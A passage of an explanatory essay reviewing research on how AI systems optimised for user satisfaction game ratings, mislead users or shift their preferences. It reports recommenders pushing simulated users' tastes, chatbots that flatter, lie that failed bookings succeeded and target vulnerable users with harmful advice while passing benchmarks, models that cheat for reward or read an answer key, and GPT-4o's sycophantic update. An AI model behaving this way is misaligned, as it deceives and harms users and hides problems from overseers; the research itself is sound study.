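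The system's behaviour then depends largely on whether there is a last step. Carroll and colleagues distinguish a horizon that ends from one that moves forward with the system. If the system plans two steps ahead but replans at every step, it serves news now and plans to serve clickbait next. It makes the same plan at the next step, so it never serves the clickbait. If the horizon instead ends with each visit to the site, every visit has a last step.

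A longer horizon can thus remove an incentive that a shorter one creates. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues, its test succeeded. But they warn that a longer horizon could also reward another kind of influence. A system optimised over six months has an incentive to preserve readers' trust, but also to get them into the habit of checking the site every hour. Their example is hypothetical, and they say it remains an open question whether deployed recommender systems learn such strategies.

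There may be no safe direction in which to adjust the horizon. In another case from the appendix, the system chooses once, at the start, between influence and inaction. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point per step, while inaction earns 1 point every step. Influence scores higher for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and inaction scores higher for all others. A developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution against influence would therefore create an incentive for it.

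A system can also have a longer horizon than its developers think. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, based on how much it predicted the user would watch during the rest of the session. That amount depends partly on what the system recommends next. Each time developers retrain such a system on what users did under its latest version, its predictions take its own later choices into account, and its recommendations change accordingly. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session from the start. They add that accurate predictions are hard to make in practice, that users' behaviour keeps shifting, and that real systems filter and reorder their recommendations, so nobody knows how closely deployed systems match that policy. Even so, it is more useful for a developer to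 ask how long a period the measure covers than how far ahead the program explicitly plans.

### Scoring each moment, or scoring everything at the end

In Bob's example, each step got its score from the Bob who lived through it. This is the real-time objective:

U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The sum runs over all steps *t*, and θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step *t*. This objective appeals to anyone who wants to maximise happiness, because it scores each experience by how good the person finds it at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because the reward for each recommendation is usually the user's immediate response, such as a click.

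The final-reward objective has the person as she is at the end score every step, including those from before she changed:

U_FR = Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This is also appealing because people often understand an experience better in hindsight. A student may hate a demanding course in October and be grateful for it in June. But the system has more to gain from influencing the person, because the evaluations of the person's earlier selves no longer count. The original Bob's −100 disappears from the total, and the converted Bob scores his conversion at +100.

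| Steps | Do nothing, either objective | Always influence, real-time objective | Always influence, final-reward objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under the final-reward objective, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him as he is, even with a one-step horizon, so a short horizon does not protect him.

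The final-reward objective does better with clickbait. The disillusioned reader looks back on the clickbait and scores it low, so the best policy is to serve honest news throughout. Conversion, by contrast, makes Bob approve of what the system did to him. A final evaluation therefore discourages influence that people come to regret and encourages influence that they come to endorse. People usually endorse engineered preferences, as Alice did when she approved of what her assistant had done.

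The real-time objective has a fault of its own, which is that it can favour influence that every version of the person objects to. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, someone initially gives inaction a score of 5 and influence a score of 0. Once influenced, she scores both 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence gets 20. She prefers inaction both before and after the influence. Over three steps, however, inaction earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

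The objective counts those 20 points the same whether the person is happier or only uses the scale more generously, because it gives equal weight to a point from any version of a person.

A defender of the real-time objective could reply that this is the right result. If the numbers are right, Bob has gained by his conversion, and anyone who disagrees must think the original Bob's −100 understates how bad it is. Carroll and colleagues answer that such corrections would never end. Over ten steps, the original Bob could block his conversion only by scoring the first act of influence below −800. But if he may choose his score to change the total, so may the converted Bob, who would raise his own scores until conversion again had the higher total.

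This answer shows that the scores alone cannot settle the dispute, but it does not refute the view that moments of happiness can be compared and added up. Anyone who holds that view needs evidence that the two Bobs use the same scale. Learned reward functions don't provide that evidence, and researchers who study life-satisfaction ratings have trouble establishing a shared scale even for ordinary people five years apart in age.

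### How close is this to training on human feedback?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and the other six are mostly attempts to reduce the incentive to change the person. They liken the final-reward objective to the standard way of training language models on human feedback. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the comparison, each token is a step, and reading it may slightly alter the annotator's state of mind. She judges the answer after reading all of it, so even her judgement of the first sentence is affected by the rest. If the answer sounds authoritative, flatters her or leaves out an awkward fact, that influences how she judges it.

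This explains well how training can come to reward a persuasive answer over a correct one, but it relies on strong assumptions. All annotators must react to an answer in the same way and begin each task in the same state of mind, unaffected by the previous answer. Training must also cover enough different situations for the lessons to carry over to new users. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that treating the effect of reading a single answer as a preference change stretches the idea.

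The model also assumes that the annotator scores each answer in the state of mind that this answer alone produced. In practice, annotators often choose between two answers after reading both. If the second answer mentions a fact that the first one left out, it may undo the first one's influence. That should make some kinds of deception harder to reward, particularly if the two answers conceal different things, but it gives much less protection if both answers flatter the annotator.

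The annotator is usually not the user, so training rewards answers that win over someone who is paid to compare them and has no further stake in the outcome. A trick that works on her may also work on users, but training doesn't directly reward it for doing so. She also reads only a short exchange, so she cannot reward a system for slowly lowering people's expectations over several months.

If a whole reply counts as a single step, the same training can be described as short-sighted, with a horizon of one. The system tries to get the best score for its next reply and ignores the rest of the conversation. Like clickbait, it may win approval now but lose trust later. Both descriptions fit the same procedure, and under either one it can reward flattery.

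The likeness is much closer when users give feedback on their own conversations. If Alice's assistant had learned from her thumbs-up after each reply, to maximise the total over a long conversation, its training would have resembled the real-time objective. Training on a single rating from her at the end would have resembled the final-reward objective. In both cases, the system can change the person who gives the score. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody outside the companies knew that training on the sum of such ratings was common practice.

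If the strong assumptions fail, the learned reward function is some blend of many people's judgements, made in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect that optimising this blend would still create influence incentives, because it would avoid them only if it happened to strike the right balance between conflicting evaluations. That seems likely, but the argument is informal and does not show in which direction the system would push people.

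### Influence without intent

The systems in these examples need not intend to manipulate anyone, or even represent people's preferences. An influence incentive is defined only by which policies score best and how people's evaluations develop under them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy, acting at random, may well change what people like, compared with having no system at all. If it does, there is an influence incentive, even though the change does not increase the system's reward.

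Tom Everitt and co-authors had earlier used a narrower notion, under which a system has an incentive to change a person's evaluations if being able to set them directly would change its score. The random system has no such incentive. The narrower notion covers the cases in which changing the person is useful to the system. These are more worrying, because a more capable system would presumably get better at changing the person. The broader notion also covers changes that are side effects, though the distinction may matter little to the person affected.

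A system needs no motive, but three things must be true before it changes people for the sake of its score. The change must be possible, training must come across it, and it must earn more than it costs. The most concrete of the paper's examples shows how each of these can fail. It is a thought experiment based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions into pots or carry finished soups to the counter. Each soup is worth 25 points. On top of that, she gets up to 1 point of enjoyment whenever she does a task, depending on how much she likes it:

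R_θ = change in score + θ × (onion delivered) + (1 − θ) × (soup delivered)

At θ = 0 she enjoys only carrying soups, and at θ = 1 only handling onions. Doing either task makes her like it more. Handling an onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and carrying a soup moves it halfway towards 0.

Every soup takes three onions, so someone who loves onions can enjoy herself three times per soup, while someone who loves carrying soups can do so only once. Under either the real-time or the final-reward objective, the robot does best if it turns a soup-lover into an onion-lover. It can do so by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches an onion. After one onion θ is 1/2, after two it is 3/4 and after three it is 7/8. Without any persuasion, she comes to prefer the option she can still reach, much like Elster's fox.

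If her tastes were fixed, or if the robot could not block her way to the plates, no policy would change what she likes. If the robot never happened to block the plates during training, or moved away before she gave up, it would not learn that blocking raises its reward. Blocking also has to gain more reward than the delay loses. Carroll and colleagues assume that speed does not matter in their version of the game. If the pair delivered even one fewer soup because of the stand-off, the robot would lose at least 25 points to gain at most 2 on each later soup, so it would need about 13 more soups to make up the loss. In a short game it would do better to let her carry the soups.

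## Have trained systems learned to game satisfaction?

Several trained systems have learned to game satisfaction, mostly in experiments with simulated people. Recommenders have shifted simulated users towards tastes that produced more clicks, and chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-ups have learned to flatter and lie. The researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated people behaved, so each result depends partly on their assumptions.

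The results also differ in what the system changed. In some, it gamed the report, perhaps by flattering the person, so that she gave a higher rating although her beliefs and wants had not changed. In others, it changed her beliefs by misleading her about the facts, and she gave a higher rating as a result. An engineered preference requires more than either, because she must come to want something easier to supply.

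### Recommenders and simulated readers

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked which training methods lead a recommender to make people's clicks easier to predict, as Russell feared. A short-sighted learner may never associate its current actions with their later benefits, so the incentive stays hidden from it.

Krueger and colleagues first tested this in a simple game. At each step the learner can cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point immediately and raises it by a full point at the next step. The learner was set to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations now often learned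 to cooperate. Each learner was still set to maximise only its current reward, but those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit when the selection took place, so they were more likely to be copied.

The same researchers then built a toy news service. Each type of reader has a level of interest in each type of article and a level of loyalty to the service. When the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, the reader's interest in that type rises, and her loyalty rises or falls depending on how much she likes the article. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict clicks, either with ordinary training alone or with population-based training added.

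With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Better predictions could explain some of this change, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training still produced more change in readers' interests above 60 per cent accuracy but less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

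The readers' interests changed, which is a change in preferences. The mix of readers also changed, and usually only one type was left after a few hundred steps. As with the canteen's missing diners, a change in the mix can raise measured satisfaction without changing anyone's tastes.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge how much of this they built into their simulation. Interest always rises with exposure, so the readers were certain to change somewhat whatever the recommender did. The results also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of readers, and on loyalty changing faster than interests. The researchers found that a different training method, with the same measure of success, can make the change larger. A developer who switched methods to gain accuracy would have no obvious reason to expect this.

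In 2021, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the problem "user tampering" and demonstrated it with political content. Their recommender, trained by a standard form of reinforcement learning, polarised simulated users with its early recommendations and then showed them content that suited their new views. Here too, the system changed users' preferences or opinions, and the researchers had assumed that exposure could polarise them.

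Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a more detailed model of the user. They represented her taste as a direction, like a compass bearing, and gave each item a direction too. The closer the two directions, the more she engages with the item. The probability that she picks item *x* from the list she sees is

P(x) ∝ (share of the list that is *x*) × exp(β xᵀu)

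where *u* is her current taste, xᵀu is her engagement with the item, and β is again the reliability of her choices. After each list, her taste shifts towards whatever would be convenient to like, given what she now expects the service to show her. The idea comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. It makes the simulated user behave rather like Elster's fox.

All the users started with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made β depend on taste, so that users with tastes near 270 degrees chose much more consistently than users near 80 degrees. Consistent users produce more engagement because they reliably pick the items that suit them. The researchers then used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train one recommender to maximise engagement over the whole interaction and another to maximise it only at the next step.

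The far-sighted recommender achieved a total engagement of 7.49, 31 per cent more than the short-sighted one's 5.71. It did this by moving users' tastes away from where they started and into one region. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same items by users' original tastes, the far-sighted recommender got −0.08, or about zero, while the short-sighted one got 1.99.

People's tastes also change by themselves, so the researchers made a second comparison, with the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. The far-sighted recommender did even worse by that standard (−1.09 against 2.01), so natural drift doesn't explain the result. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

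This is the clearest demonstration of an engineered preference among these experiments, and also one of the most contrived. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. They put a profitable region into the space of possible tastes and gave users a tendency to adapt. Given both, a standard algorithm found its way there without anyone telling it to change people. Whether real users' tastes have such regions, and whether a recommender can push people into them, is a separate question that no simulation can answer. (The 2022 paper also tests a penalty on such shifts.)

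### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-ups

Companies usually pay people to judge language models' replies, but user ratings are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot might learn from these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model simulated the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that makes well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated the training on new conversations with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

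The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Another language model wrote their opening situations, about 128,000 in total, across four kinds of use.

In the first, called therapy-talk, a user describes a strong wish to do something harmful, such as using drugs or behaving violently, and gives a good rating if the chatbot supports the wish. The chatbot learned to encourage it and even to give practical advice. In the political conversations, the chatbot inferred a user's opinion from the question and learned to agree emphatically, however extreme the opinion was. These are mainly gamed reports, because the users already had the wish or opinion and the chatbot earned its rating by approving. Such encouragement might make real people more attached to a harmful wish, but the chatbot could earn good ratings in the experiment without that change.

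In the second kind of use, a customer asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails. The customer can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it kept asking for details as if it had not tried yet, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea because of the weather. A customer who gives a thumbs-up because she thinks she has a ticket has acquired a false belief, but her preferences haven't changed. She will presumably withdraw her approval when she finds out she has no ticket.

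The remaining conversations, called action-advice, come closest to showing a changed preference. The user is undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette for the first time. If she does it, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, and she tends to rate the chatbot more highly for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The change is at least partly in their beliefs, though it might also be in their preferences. Someone who would refuse a cigarette if she knew the risks has been misinformed and may not have acquired a new taste. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

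The researchers set up the simulated users to give harmful replies good ratings, so a perfect optimiser would be bound to produce such replies. It was less certain that this method would produce them from a model with safety training, because it explores only by sampling the model's own replies and checking which score well. The starting model was almost entirely well behaved, apart from some of its action-advice, yet the harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds and became more extreme. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the original.

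There is also some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and co-authors, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The models changed the evaluators' beliefs, and the stakes were lower.

### Finding the vulnerable 2 per cent

Most people who tell a chatbot about a drug problem would probably not reward it for recommending more drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Most users gave good ratings to responsible advice, but a vulnerable minority still rewarded encouragement. The vulnerable users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and the other users' profiles contained hints that they were independent.

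Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the vulnerable users' profiles did not describe them as gullible. The researchers had supplied a difference between the groups and a reason to treat them differently, but they did not tell the chatbot to look for that difference.

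A chatbot gets higher ratings if it gives harmful replies only to the users they please, because the same replies would offend many others. Suppose that encouraging drug use gains one point from a vulnerable user and loses one point from anyone else. A chatbot that encourages everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user, while one that encourages only the vulnerable 2 per cent gains an average of 0.02. That gain is large enough for training to reinforce the behaviour, but a developer watching the average rating would hardly notice it.

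Public benchmarks did not detect the harmful behaviour either. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Even models trained only on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original, and the therapy model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users showed no difference. The benchmark prompts lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. An auditor would have had to examine conversations like those used in training, particularly the ones with vulnerable users, and outside auditors seldom have access to these.

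When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before it answered, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. When they switched only the user's character traits, it found a justification for whichever reply training had rewarded. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of arguing for what one already wants to do. The finding suggests that developers can't rely on a model's own explanations to find the problem. It is poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

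### Filtering and further safety training

An obvious remedy is to discard conversations in which a user has rewarded something harmful. Williams and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation before training and veto the ones it considered harmful. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the vetoed replies as examples of what not to do.

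Filtering often helped, but none of these versions was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which the checker was less likely to catch. A customer who has lost interest in her trip may be satisfied and not wrongly believe she has a ticket, so she is also less likely to find out that anything went wrong.

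The checker recognised most of the harmful replies in the therapy and political conversations and vetoed a large share of them, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed. More generally, if the reward still favours harm, training will tend towards whatever harm the filter lets through.

The researchers also mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of better and worse replies. Even when these made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though they did improve the chatbot's scores on the benchmarks. A company relying on those benchmarks could have concluded that it had solved the problem while vulnerable users were still getting nearly the same advice.

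### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial example came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so we cannot tell from it whether the ratings alone would have produced the same model. Unlike the simulations,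 though, this case involved ratings from real people.

OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial of the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model, and it gave more weight to the favourable results. The trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured users' approval, and the new reward signal also favoured responses that users approved of.

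Most of this looks like gaming the report, since the model gained approval by agreeing with people. When it validated a false suspicion, it may also have changed or strengthened the user's beliefs. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of what users believed or wanted before and after, so readers cannot tell from it whether users' preferences changed.

The chatbots in the 2024 experiments often applied what they had learned in one kind of conversation to others. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and co-authors in which models that had learned to cheat for reward went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour, though they still learned to cheat. One possible reason is that they no longer associated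 cheating with being a badly behaved AI. A model that learns to flatter users for higher satisfaction ratings might pick up worse habits in a similar way, but this is a conjecture, because MacDiarmid's models were not trying to please anyone.

Other work has looked for what produces sycophancy inside a model. Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes an Anthropic study in which researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters with particular emotions and recorded the internal activity that went with each emotion. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for "loving", the model became more sycophantic. So even a much newer model than Llama-3 can be made more sycophantic, although the experiment doesn't show that training on ratings would have this effect.

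### Raising an AI model's own score

Satisfaction measures for AI models can also be optimised. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 project from the Center for AI Safety, set out to measure "functional wellbeing" in language models, meaning that they behave as though some things are good for them and others bad. It does not claim that the models are conscious. The researchers then searched for inputs that would raise the models' scores.

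As Iwan Williams describes the method, the researchers put transcripts of two conversations into a model's input, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They collected such choices from 56 models, for images and audio clips as well as conversations. They then fitted a model in which each experience has an average value μ and a spread σ. In its standard form, it gives the probability that the model prefers experience A to experience B as

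P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. The larger the gap compared with the spreads, the more predictable the choice.

On the resulting scale, zero separates good experiences from bad. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30, helping with code +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, and a user's attempt to make the model break its rules −1.63. The researchers also asked models to rate how happy each experience had made them, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings correlated with the values inferred from choices at 0.47 on average, and the agreement was closer in larger models.

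The researchers created the inputs that raise the score, which they call "euphorics", by optimising directly on the models' choices. For text, they used reinforcement learning to find passages that a model preferred. One begins with warm sunlight, a gentle breeze and the sound of children's laughter. For images, they adjusted the pixels step by step to make the model's preference as strong as possible. People see only noise in these images, but models described some of them as kittens, smiling faces or a Buddha in a lush garden. In contrived tests, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

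The optimisation used only choices between two options, yet the euphorics also raised the models' happiness ratings and made their replies more cheerful. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying thing. This is better evidence than a single rating, because a trick that exploited only the wording of one question would not have changed all three measures.

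However, that underlying thing need not be pleasure. Iwan Williams argues that the measures could instead reflect what a model prefers, what it judges valuable, what it believes about its own feelings, or the character it is playing. A model that has learned how a friendly assistant talks would probably choose sunlight and laughter, rate them a 7 and reply cheerfully, whether or not it had any state resembling happiness. If so, the measures would agree because the model was playing the same role in each.

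The researchers' strongest answer comes from simple statistical predictors they trained on the internal activity of twelve models. These correctly predicted the models' choices 82.9 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the scale fitted to the choices themselves (84.6 per cent). The information was present before anyone asked the model which experience it preferred, so the question did not create it. But Iwan Williams points out that the researchers did not alter this activity to see whether the choices would change. He credits a later study by Gilg and co-authors with doing so. It found an effect in Gemma-3-27B but none in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Even the positive result concerns choices, and choosing between two tasks does not require enjoying either.

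The project also let models end conversations, and they tended to do so more often in conversations that scored low. Iwan Williams considers this closer to a real test, because creatures in discomfort try to get away. But the link was much stronger in some models than in others, and developers may have trained models to treat certain requests as inappropriate. That training alone could lead a model both to leave such a conversation and to report that it had been unhappy.

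*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) finds that changing only how a situation is described can shift what models report about themselves, and warns against taking a company's word that its AI "reports being content". People's answers also depend on wording, but researchers have other grounds for thinking that people have feelings to report.

Jhaveri and colleagues defend trying to measure functional welfare for a more modest purpose, which is to find out whether it predicts misconduct. They define functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's sense of how well it is doing at its goals. They propose three tests. First, several indicators should agree. Second, the supposed state should predict behaviour outside the situation that produced it. Third, if developers have trained a model to be in a better state, that model should still differ from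 the original when both receive the same conversation history.

Jhaveri and colleagues applied these tests to Gemma 3 27B. Repeatedly rejecting the model's answers raised several indicators of frustration. It also made the model 38 percentage points more likely to break the rules by reading an answer key. Training the model on solutions it had narrated itself reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even when the history of rejection was identical. The researchers call these results preliminary.

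If these measures hold up, frustration in this sense is useful to monitor whether or not the model feels anything. Iwan Williams could accept that without calling the frustration displeasure. The experiment also shows how training can raise a model's score without improving its treatment, since the trained model received the same rejections but showed less frustration. Whether that benefits the model depends on whether it has welfare, which these measures can't determine.

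The euphorics are best classified as gamed reports. They could be more than that if the models have feelings, but the evidence so far is about what models choose and say. They don't show an engineered preference either, because the optimisation changed the input and left the model unchanged. It found what the model already favoured and supplied an extreme version.

### The poor evidence for changed preferences

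Gamed reports are the easiest of the three to demonstrate. A system only has to find replies that people reward too generously, and the OpenAI episode suggests that this can happen outside the laboratory. The evidence for changed beliefs is also fairly good. The booking chatbot learned to lie to simulated customers, and Wen and co-authors found that trained models could mislead real evaluators.

Only the recommender simulations clearly show preferences changing, and in those the researchers wrote the rules for how exposure changes taste. None of the experiments with language models followed users long enough to see their tastes develop. Theory suggests that influencing users should earn more reward over longer horizons, so Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this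 to unstable training, so a better method might give a different result.

To show that training had engineered a preference, researchers would need to study people whose tastes change in ways the researchers did not specify, and compare them with people who used a different system or none. They would also have to distinguish changes in what people want from changes in what they believe. For example, if users of a booking assistant travelled less, researchers could correct any false beliefs the users had formed about the trips, then see whether the users still preferred to stay at home.

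## Do AI systems change what their users expect and want?

Experiments with real people show that users like AI systems that flatter them. There is some evidence that these systems also raise the standards by which users judge other people, but very little that they permanently change what users want. These effects are easy to confuse. Someone who tries an expensive café may enjoy the coffee there and then find her coffee at home disappointing, because her standard has risen. But if the café closes and she is content with her coffee at home six months later, her preferences have not permanently changed.

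### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

The best evidence of a change in standards comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three AI assistants or to none. The sycophantic assistant agreed with users and supported their views, the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned what users said. All three ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each participant with an assistant was to have 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

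People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is small, at 0.20 standard deviations (d = 0.20). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56 per cent of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03).

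The result is also exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues said in advance that they would measure social satisfaction, but it was not one of their four main outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of those four: how well people felt other humans understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The more outcomes a study measures, the more likely it is to find a difference in at least one by chance. The p-value of 0.022 is adjusted for comparisons between several assistants, but apparently not for the number of outcomes.

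A neutral assistant that sets out several perspectives might help people get on better with their friends, so the neutral group's satisfaction may have risen while the sycophantic group's stayed the same. The group without an assistant could have helped to show whether this happened, but its members answered surveys only at the beginning and end and gave no ratings during the three weeks.

### Did flattery raise the standard for friends?

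Ibrahim and colleagues think that the sycophantic assistant made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much the narrower gap mattered, multiplying the assistant's effect on the gap by the strength of the link between the gap and social satisfaction. The estimated loss in satisfaction through the narrower gap was 0.079 points, or 41 per cent of the total difference. After they adjusted for the gap, the difference in satisfaction between the groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13).

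This supports their explanation only weakly, because they could assign the assistants at random but not the gap. Someone who had a bad week with her friends would feel less understood by them and enjoy their company less, whatever her assistant had told her.

The gap is also one rating subtracted from another, which makes the calculation hard to interpret. The sycophantic assistant made people feel more understood by the AI but did not significantly change how understood they felt by humans. Yet the AI rating alone did not explain the lower satisfaction. The link between the gap and satisfaction may therefore come mostly from the rating of humans, since people who feel understood by their friends enjoy seeing them more. If so, the multiplication would produce an apparent effect even if the assistant had raised nobody's standards.

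A shorter experiment by the same researchers measured expectations directly. In it, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant, then imagined discussing it with a particular friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). This is better evidence that flattery shifts expectations, though only for the next few minutes, and the participants did not actually have the conversation they imagined.

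In the three-week study, the sycophantic assistant also weakened participants' preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than from the assistant. On this measure, one of the study's main outcomes, participants still leaned towards asking people, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group (d = 0.19). The shift appeared early and lasted throughout the study. Participants also increasingly felt that the assistant understood them, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

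In the earlier model, satisfaction depends on conditions minus the reference level, so lower expectations raised the score. Here the friends are as good as before, but the reference level for them has risen, so satisfaction with them falls. A developer who collects ratings only of the assistant would miss this decline. The assistant's figures might even improve, if people who find their friends less satisfying use it more.

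### Why users choose agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three assistants, without labels and in random order, and asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so these were first impressions, but they suggest that letting users pick an assistant's style would not by itself protect them from flattery.

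In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how one conversation with a sycophantic model changes people's view of a quarrel. They first gave 11 language models Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people spend eight rounds of conversation discussing a real conflict from their past with one of two AI assistants. One assistant treated the user's behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. People who talked to the first assistant rated themselves as more in the right than those who talked to the second, by about 1.04 points on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. In a companion experiment, 804 people read a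 post from the same forum about a quarrel, imagined that they had written it, and then read a single AI reply. The differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

These figures may overstate the effect of flattery, because the comparison assistant told people that they had behaved badly, so the difference also includes the effect of criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral assistants in a further study of 1,099 people and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so their results do not strictly conflict, but criticism may explain much of what Cheng and colleagues found.

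Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the assistant again for similar questions. The evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title is largely this stated intention, together with higher trust. These findings show that people liked the assistant, but not that they would have found it hard to do without.

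### How users rated conversations that could harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act in ways that do not fit her values. Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

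A language model rated each conversation on a four-level scale. The most common severe rating was for potential for false beliefs, which the model gave to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment. These rates are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also had no comparison group, so the rates do not show how often a talk with a friend would carry the same risks.

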